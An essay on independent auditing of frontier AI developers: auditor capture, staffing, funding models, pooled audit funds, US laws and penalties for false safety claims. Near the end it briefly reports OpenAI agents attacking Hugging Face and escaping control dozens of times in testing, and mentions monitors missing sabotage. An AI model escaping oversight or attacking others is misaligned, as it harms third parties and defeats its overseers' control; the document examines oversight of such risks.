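Chiodo worries that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks "really become part of the company". The law professor Lilian Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, and Von Arx values access to employees because they point out what an evaluator has missed. The conversations that make an audit informative may therefore also make auditors reluctant to offend the company.

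METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that many METR staff would have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who can't normally audit someone they have lived with or dated. The field is also a small job market. During the November assessment, one METR team member discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

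METR guards against leniency mainly through how it is funded. It relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. This removes one motive for leniency, but friendship, career hopes and the wish to be invited back remain.

METR's published findings are some evidence against capture. METR said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and that the company's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" could have been more informative. Its main finding, rapid acceleration, is weaker evidence because Amodei had already publicly raised the same concern.

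Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. A smaller version of this problem arose during the November assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models' capabilities and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

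The evaluators respond by insisting on the right to describe the limits of their own work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce adds that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public oversight. When evaluators publish their limits, they warn readers not to treat silence as approval and embarrass companies that refuse too much, but readers still can't learn from this how Anthropic divides its computing.

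### How many auditor-weeks are there?

METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. The six people at Anthropic equal nearly a quarter of the technical staff. If METR placed six technical staff in each of four companies, it would have one left for all its other work, including designing tests and investigating incidents.

A rough estimate of the work needed is:

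auditor-weeks per year = companies × audits per year × team size × weeks per audit

METR's November assessment studied one question at one company and took about 2.5 people 11 weeks, or 27.5 auditor-weeks. Apollo Research's pilot will take six people about 17 weeks, or roughly 100 auditor-weeks. If METR's 25 technical staff each worked 44 weeks a year and spent half that time on audits, they would supply 550 auditor-weeks a year. The programmes below are hypothetical examples.

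| Illustrative programme | Calculation | Auditor-weeks per year | Compared with METR's 550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow question a year at each of four companies | 4 × 1 × 2.5 × 11 | 110 | One-fifth |
| Two broader audits a year at each of ten companies | 10 × 2 × 5 × 11 | 1,100 | Twice |
| Quarterly audits of ten companies by larger teams | 10 × 4 × 10 × 11 | 4,400 | Eight times |

Today's evaluators can therefore manage occasional studies of a few companies, but regular and thorough audits of the whole industry would need many more people. How many more depends heavily on the size of each audit team. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. This would favour the estimate in the last row or a larger one.

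Staff can also come from groups other than METR. Apollo Research and Transluce are active, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Gray Swan and other companies sell security testing. Governments have their own testers at AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. But these groups can't simply pool their staff, since someone good at finding jailbreaks may know little about virology or how a company allocates its computers.

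### Why money alone doesn't close the gap

Much more money may become available. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, which is a combined average of at least $400 million a year. If an evaluator cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, and the whole $400 million went on staff, it would pay for 1,000 people. If they spent half their time on audits, they could supply 22,000 auditor-weeks a year, five times what the largest programme in the table requires.

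Evaluators would have to compete with AI companies for those 1,000 people, because the skills that make someone a good auditor of AI research also make them valuable to an AI company, as the job offer to METR's team member shows. When one evaluator hires from another, the total number of auditors stays the same. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for Redwood Research in the summer, now appears on METR's list of technical staff. METR has also hired from doctoral programmes and made some of its contractors full-time employees. Hiring new graduates enlarges the field, but they need experience before they can challenge a company's senior researchers.

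A larger audit team also needs more of the company's time. The developer's staff have to find the data, explain it, answer questions and check the draft for secrets. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR thanked staff at all four companies for their substantial effort in a process that had no established template. Hundreds of auditors would need far more help, often from the same few engineers who understand a particular system.

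Evaluators also lack agreed standards. Anthropic acknowledges that none yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its terms at OpenAI. That should help readers compare how much freedom two evaluators had, but it won't make their conclusions comparable if one studied training records and the other ran hacking tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

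Some delays also remain however many people do the work. Suppose contracts, security checks and redactions take six weeks in total, and the analysis takes 27.5 auditor-weeks. With *n* auditors who can divide the analysis perfectly, the whole process takes

6 + 27.5/*n* weeks.

A team of 2.5 auditors finishes in 17 weeks, a team of five in 11.5, and a team of 25 in just over seven. The largest team costs ten times as much per week as the smallest but still takes more than two-fifths as long, because its auditors spend most of their time waiting. A real team would do worse, since 25 people can't all interview the same engineer at once.

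## Who pays the auditor and who chooses the auditor

An evaluator with enough staff and time may still have reasons to be lenient with a developer. How strong those reasons are depends largely on who pays for the audit, selects the auditor, sets the scope and decides what to publish. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For instance, METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic decides whether to give METR access and can require some redactions.

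A developer that chooses its own auditors can distort the public record even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a competent auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. If the system's developer hires three such auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only the most favourable report, its chance of an undeserved pass is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A developer can also distort the record by limiting what auditors examine. If it asks an auditor to examine only its public chatbot, the auditor can truthfully report no serious problem while staff use a riskier model inside the company.

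### How credit ratings went wrong

An auditor paid by the client it audits has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and hopes to keep it for another nine years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor 0.3 × 9 × $200,000, or $540,000, in expected profit. If an undeserved pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, discovery would have to cost the auditor more than $10.8 million for the harsh report to be the more profitable choice. With a 20% chance of discovery, the threshold would be $2.7 million.

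Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, once earned their money from investors who bought their manuals. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. A common explanation for the change is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying, which is the same free-rider problem that discourages businesses from paying for checks on AI. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie later compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

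Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities built from bundles of mortgages. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities that received that rating that year.

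Payment was only one cause. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, and investor-paid agencies might have made the same mistake. But an agency that looked hard for the mistake would have risked losing business to one that didn't.

Defenders of the system argued that an agency's reputation was worth more to it than any single fee. This argument is stronger when mistakes show up quickly. The mortgage ratings took years to fail, and an auditor who wrongly accepts a claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" will usually look right for a long time.

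### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that different rules can make auditors more honest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013), a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator.

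Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. The new rules changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set in advance.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
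- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they became more truthful only where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come merely from using better auditors.

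The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator had accurate figures. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

The central lesson probably applies to AI, since it concerns auditors' incentives. But a particulate reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney within weeks, whereas a judgment that risk is "low rather than very low" can't be remeasured in this way. The closest equivalent for AI would be to repeat particular parts of an audit, such as counting how often a monitor misses sabotage, and allow for random variation between runs.

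The researchers also introduced their changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. This matters for AI because some changes would take much more work than others. Drawing an auditor's name at random takes almost no work, but repeating METR's November assessment of Anthropic in full would take the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff another 11 weeks.

Gujarat also had many auditors, hundreds of factories and a regulator that could act on bad results. AI has a handful of leading developers and few qualified auditors, many of whom know the developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues worry about an ideological "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share the same ideas about which risks matter. Assigning auditors at random won't help much if they all overlook the same risks.

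### Other ways to pay

The main funding models change different decisions.

| Model | Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-paid | The company | The company | Mostly the company | Mostly the company |
| Philanthropic | Donors | The evaluator offers, and the company accepts or refuses | Both, by negotiation | Both, by negotiation |
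| Tax-funded | Taxpayers | The government | The government, within the access it can get | The government |
| Insurer-paid | The insurer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer, which usually keeps the findings private |
| Regulator-ordered (UK skilled-person reviews) | The company | The regulator or the company | The regulator | The regulator, which usually keeps the report private |
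| Levy for an overseer (US company audits) | The company pays its auditor and a fee for the overseer | The company | Law and auditing standards | The company files the audit opinion; the overseer publishes parts of its inspections |
| Levy for a reviewer (US drug approval) | The company | A public agency, using its own staff | The agency | The agency |

When philanthropy funds an audit, the developer no longer pays the auditor but still controls access to its models. A foundation created because its founders fear AI may also welcome an alarming result more than a reassuring one, and an evaluator that needs its next grant will know this. A security company that sells protection against the dangers it reports has a similar reason to prefer alarming results.

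Governments can choose questions that nobody else wants to fund, but their budgets and priorities change with elections. Kalkar and colleagues also mention salary caps, which make it especially hard to hire people who could work at an AI company instead.

Insurers have good reason to want the truth, because they pay when things go wrong. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $100 million accident from a $10 billion one, and the claims about AI that most worry people are about the larger kind. Many insurers also don't know whether they will cover AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude it.

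In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer. This model is useful for investigating a specific suspicion, such as a report that an AI company's safety filters were off, but less useful for finding a fault that nobody suspects. Kalkar and colleagues note that someone would have to define what justifies ordering a review of an AI company.

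The two American levies pay for different things. Public companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, but since 2002 they have also had to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of those auditors' work. Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the review itself. FDA staff examine the results of the clinical trials but do not repeat the trials, which the company still runs or commissions.

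Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992, when reviews often took more than two years. The fees came with review deadlines, and reviews became faster. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of their data. A reviewer funded by a levy can still be under pressure to hurry, even if the company has no say in who the reviewer is.

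A company could also give up control of the money voluntarily. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust, so in the long run it still has to care what Meta thinks of it.

### A pooled fund for AI audits

Kalkar and colleagues combine parts of these models in a proposal for paying independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies licensed to assess AI systems against set criteria. Companies would have to pay into a common fund that they don't control. The process would work like this:

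1. A legislature makes companies pay in advance, with higher fees for more complex work. A public body approves the fund's budget and fees, and an outside auditor examines its accounts every year.
2. An oversight body decides which IVOs qualify, and for what. A licence to assess classroom tutoring software wouldn't cover tests of hacking ability.
3. A separately governed fund administrator invites bids. Each IVO submits a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee rules out inadequate plans before it compares prices. The company can object that an IVO is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, but it can't choose a replacement.
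4. The IVO carries out the plan. If the company refuses to hand over evidence, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The IVO can also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company can't win a pass by withholding records.
5. The administrator pays the IVO as it reaches agreed milestones, without seeing the findings. A favourable result earns nothing extra, and neither does a longer list of failures.
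6. The company responds and fixes what it can, and the IVO tests the repairs. If they still disagree about the findings, a panel of other IVOs reviews them.
7. The company and the oversight body receive the full report. The public receives a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations.

The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating audits, retesting systems and responding to incidents. Written rules would determine when the administrator releases this money, and neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto its use. Someone could then check a suspicious passing result without first persuading the company to pay for it.

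Air pollution research shows how this can work. The Health Effects Institute is funded by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, but keeps both out of its review of research. In the late 1990s, industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles to early death. The institute had a new team reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, although carmakers had helped pay for the work and had no reason to want that result. The reanalysis took about three years, which would be uncomfortably long for AI.

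Suppose the fund covers ten AI companies and audits each of them twice a year, with five people working for 11 weeks on each audit. If each evaluator costs $400,000 a year and spends half their time on audits, an audit costs about $1 million and the year's 20 audits cost $20 million. Another $4 million would pay to repeat four of them in full, or parts of many more. These figures leave out administration and the fund's other jobs, which include training new evaluators and publishing general findings.

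The proposal has two gaps. It pays IVOs for following an approved plan competently, whereas Gujarat's auditors eventually earned more for accuracy. The fund could reward accuracy using the results of the repeat tests that the reserve would already pay for. The proposal also gives the public little information, only a short statement and some anonymous statistics. A redacted report would make it easier to check an IVO's reasoning.

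Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the bodies in the proposal don't exist yet, and say that current enthusiasm for IVOs is moving faster than the work of designing them.

### What American laws change

Kalkar and colleagues summarize eight American laws and bills and describe none of them as creating such a fund or assigning auditors to companies. The most relevant are listed below, with their status as of October 2026.

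| Law or bill | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large developers every year from 2028 | No licensing body; auditors must meet conditions in the law | Enacted July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency | Enacted September 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No, it creates a voluntary pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection, up to five IVOs | Passed May 2026 |
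| FRONTIER AI Act | Yes, very large developers every six months | The US Department of Commerce | Introduced July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier models, every six months | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest of the enacted laws. It passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG, a news site about state and local government. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

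These developers will retain their own auditors, which normally means choosing and paying them. The auditors must be "financially independent" of AI companies, but the audit fee evidently doesn't count against that, since otherwise no paid auditor could qualify. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), auditors must also have relevant expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest. These conditions exclude some unsuitable auditors, but the developer can still choose the most lenient of the rest.

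Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Cooley writes that auditors will assess compliance with the Act, while DLA Piper (2026) quotes a narrower duty to audit compliance with the section on "frontier AI frameworks". These are the published plans in which developers define their thresholds for catastrophic risk and explain what they will do about them. On the narrower reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has a suitable plan and follows it, so a developer that follows a weak plan could still get a clean report.

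Illinois has stronger publication rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer therefore can't commission an official audit and keep it secret, though it may still be able to consult several auditors informally before hiring one.

Under California's SB 813, an organisation can become an approved independent verification organisation (IVO) by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire one. The state's approval should help customers recognise a serious evaluator, but it won't help them if a developer has no evaluation at all or chooses which approved IVO to approach. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

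Connecticut encourages companies to volunteer by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. That reward also makes shopping around for an IVO more attractive. With the 20% error rate from earlier, a company that could try all five IVOs and keep only the best result would have a 67% chance of an undeserved pass. The state could prevent this by making companies register every assessment before it begins.

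The FRONTIER AI Act would let the federal government control who qualifies as an auditor and would make assessments compulsory, but Congress had not passed it by October. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is at an even earlier stage. Kalkar and colleagues report that this draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct and would override some state laws on AI. The immunity would stop a developer from threatening its auditor with a ruinous lawsuit, but it would also protect a careless auditor.

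### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, have an internal team check the controls, have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether they work, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

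When they met officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who started on 31 December and took as long as METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic would finish in mid-March, six weeks after the target date for the boards' reviews. A board committee could therefore review compliance before the audit was finished, and find that the company had complied by hiring an auditor.

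Each company will apparently choose its own auditor. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) complains in an opinion article that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped to design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in rules that favour accredited firms. The criticism is still correct, because a brief inspection of paperwork could satisfy the promise as well as a demanding investigation could.

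The accord is an improvement for any signatory that would otherwise have had no outside auditor. But it still lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors, much as banks chose and paid their rating agencies.

### Objections to taking the choice away

**Small developers might not be able to afford it.** In the example of ten companies, an equal share of the $24 million would be $2.4 million each. That is about 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.005% for one that earns $50 billion. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms will leave gaps in the market.

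A fee based on revenue would largely solve this. If two of the companies earned $50 billion each and the other eight earned $500 million each, the large ones would pay about $11.5 million each and the small ones about $115,000 each. Drug fees offer a precedent. The FDA charged about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026 to review a new drug application with clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Legislators can also exempt small developers, as Illinois does for its audits, though a small company may still build a dangerous model.

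**Assigning an auditor takes time.** Kalkar and colleagues cite an average gap of about two months between model releases at leading developers. If bidding, objections and security checks take six weeks and the audit takes 11 weeks, the result arrives after about four months, by which time the company may have released two newer models. Under their scheme, a finding applies only to the version the IVO assessed.

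The administrator could assign an IVO to a company for two or three years instead of making a new assignment for each model. The IVO would then already have its clearances and know whom to ask for records. It would also have time to become friendly with the company's staff, so the administrator would have to rotate IVOs and spend some of the reserve on checks by reviewers with no ties to the company. This seems a better compromise than taking new bids for every model.

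**Companies could capture the fund.** In the example with revenue-based fees, the two largest companies supply 96% of the money. They couldn't legally withhold it, but they could lobby for lower fees or friendlier administrators. The drug industry already negotiates its fees and the FDA's performance goals with the agency every five years.

The prospect of a job can also influence an inspector. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and some of KPMG's senior staff used confidential information from the board to learn which of the firm's audits would be inspected. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct. The levy had made the board financially secure, but its employees still wanted to work for the firms they inspected.

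Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, along with a body that audits the auditors. In such a small field, though, a cooling-off period keeps some of the best-qualified people out of jobs where they are needed. Even a partly captured fund may be better than direct payment, since a company would have to influence a committee in public view and couldn't quietly hire a different auditor. But legislators shouldn't assume that a fund is independent just because it pays the auditor.

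**Auditors might check only what they planned to check.** An IVO that wins work with a detailed plan, and gets paid for completing it, has little reason to follow an unexpected lead. No plan would have included a search for the forgotten setting that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractors.

Kalkar and colleagues allow an IVO to change its plan if it explains why, but the oversight body has to review any resulting change to scope or budget. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. The simplest way to reconcile these would be to leave part of every budget unassigned. If five people worked on an audit for 11 weeks and a fifth of their time were unassigned, they would have 11 auditor-weeks to pursue whatever looked odd, without asking permission or promising a result.

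Legislators who find a pooled fund too ambitious could start with repeat checks. Illinois could let developers keep hiring their own auditors but charge developers a small levy to fund a second team, which would redo a random sample of the work, much as the PCAOB inspects financial audits. In the earlier example, raising the chance of exposure from 5% to 20% cut the penalty needed to keep an auditor honest from $10.8 million to $2.7 million. Because the Gujarat experiment tested its reforms together, nobody knows whether repeat checks would be enough on their own. Illinois has until 2028 to add them, and could test this by applying them to only some of its auditors at first.

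## Duties to prove a claim, penalties for false ones and protection for critics

Repeating an audit keeps the first auditor honest only if that auditor loses something when the results differ. Likewise, a developer that expects to earn $10 million from a false statement and lose nothing if someone exposes it has no financial reason to be careful.

### How large the penalty has to be

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed a lender who had to pay for an inspection to learn what a borrower had earned. Under his assumptions, the best arrangement was an ordinary loan in which the lender inspects only borrowers who say they can't repay, since a borrower could profit from saying so falsely. A regulator with few inspectors could likewise concentrate on claims that spare a developer expense, such as a claim that a model falls below the threshold for extra safeguards.

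Gary Becker had argued in 1968 that would-be offenders compare what they would gain with the punishment multiplied by their chance of suffering it, so a heavier penalty can make up for rare inspections. Suppose a false claim is worth *g* to the claimant, the chance that anyone checks it is *q*, the chance that the check catches the falsehood is *d*, and being caught costs the claimant *F* in total. Lying then doesn't pay if

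*q* × *d* × *F* > *g*.

If a false claim is worth $10 million, one claim in 20 is checked, and a check catches a false claim half the time, the total loss from being caught, *F*, must exceed $400 million to deter it. At the same rates, a total loss of $1 million would deter only false claims worth less than $25,000.

*F* includes damages, legal fees and lost customers as well as the fine. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, and estimated that damage to reputation cost them over 7.5 times as much as the legal penalties. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found no such effect for companies that broke environmental rules, whose market value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties. Investors and customers seem to punish a company more for cheating them than for harming strangers. A false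 claim about catastrophic risk mostly endangers people who never bought the product, so the law probably has to supply more of the penalty than it does for a false claim about a chatbot's accuracy, which cheats customers.

A regulator also can't collect more than the claimant has. To deter a start-up worth $50 million from telling the same $10 million lie, the regulator would have to check 40% of the start-up's claims.

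Checks can also wrongly reject true claims. If that happens in 5% of checks on true claims, the $400 million penalty costs an honest claimant $1 million on average, and anyone with a true claim worth less than that would do better to say nothing. Raising the penalty further would silence more honest claimants. With a more accurate check that caught 90% of false claims and rejected only 1% of true ones, a penalty of about $222 million would deter the same lie and cost an honest claimant about $111,000 on average.

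### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against an advertiser without proving that a claim is false. Under its substantiation rule, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC set out the rule in 1972, in a case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. If an ad says that tests prove a claim, the advertiser must have tests that prove it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence and what experts in the field would expect.

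The FTC has applied this to AI. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. According to the FTC, Workado said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, but the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. The final order in 2025 bars the company from making any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence and file compliance reports for four years.

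Workado could have checked this claim in an afternoon by running its detector on 20 documents of known origin. A detector with 98% accuracy would almost always classify at least 17 correctly, whereas one with 53% accuracy would do so about three times in 1,000. A developer that calls the risk of catastrophe "low" has no comparable test, and the FTC would have to decide what evidence experts would expect when the experts disagree.

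Because the rule doesn't cover vague praise, it also has the perverse effect of giving companies a reason to avoid specific claims. Workado got into trouble partly because it had published a number. Anthropic's statement in November that its newest model had "strong" safeguards would be much harder to challenge, though Anthropic has also done far more testing than Workado had.

The FTC's penalties for a first offence are weak. The Workado order, as the FTC describes it, includes no fine. The agency usually can't fine a company until the company violates an order, and each violation can then cost more than $50,000. In the formula, a first offender's *F* is therefore mostly legal fees and embarrassment.

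The agency can, however, make a company pay much of the cost of checking its claims. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency sent document demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to an unnamed Axios source cited in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The demands covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, which would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A document demand doesn't establish that anyone lied, and honest companies also have to pay to answer one.

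### False statements in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Frontier developers are those that train models with very large amounts of computing. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Statements are exempt if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances.

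The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Using the earlier probabilities of a check and of detection, that penalty deters gains of up to $25,000. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. The higher maximum would have deterred gains of up to $250,000. The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

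Two cases from Anthropic's risk reports show what a ban on false statements can miss. METR agreed with the company's February rating of the risk from automated research but thought the evidence was inadequate. Such a claim wouldn't violate the ban, though it might violate a substantiation rule. Anthropic also gave an incomplete description of its bioweapon filters, apparently without knowing that they were off for some traffic. Under SB 53's good-faith exemption, the question would be whether it was reasonable not to check. The exemption protects honest developers, but it may also be easier to claim for a developer that never looks for faults.

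Vague wording can protect a developer here too. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on proxies. The Midas Project could make its case by comparing public documents, but whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what the company meant by its own rule and on an ability that is hard to measure. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

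New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains a similar ban but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the penalties as $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The original Act would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

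New York may do more to raise *q*, the chance that a claim is checked. The Act creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and makes large developers share its running costs. The office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*, 2026), so it won't be able to check many claims soon. In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. DWT warns that the Trump administration may challenge both states' laws.

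*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the results. Some of the law's provisions make later checks easier. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction where possible, and keep the full version for five years. But reports of serious incidents are exempt from California's public records law, so independent critics can't use it to obtain them.

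OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

### Older laws with larger penalties

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over that attack, citing two much older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, on the front page of its complaint. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that a spokesperson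 replied that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large if a court counts each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a false claim has a 5% chance of being checked and a check has a 50% chance of detecting it, a penalty of that size deters gains of up to about $7.5 million. OpenAI's case may differ greatly, since a court would first have to find that its statements were misleading and then decide how to count them.

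The complaint also shows that checking a claim can be hard even for an official with subpoena power. State lawyers accuse OpenAI of answering with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Florida had already sued in June, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to Fortune (2026).

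### A justification for the regulator

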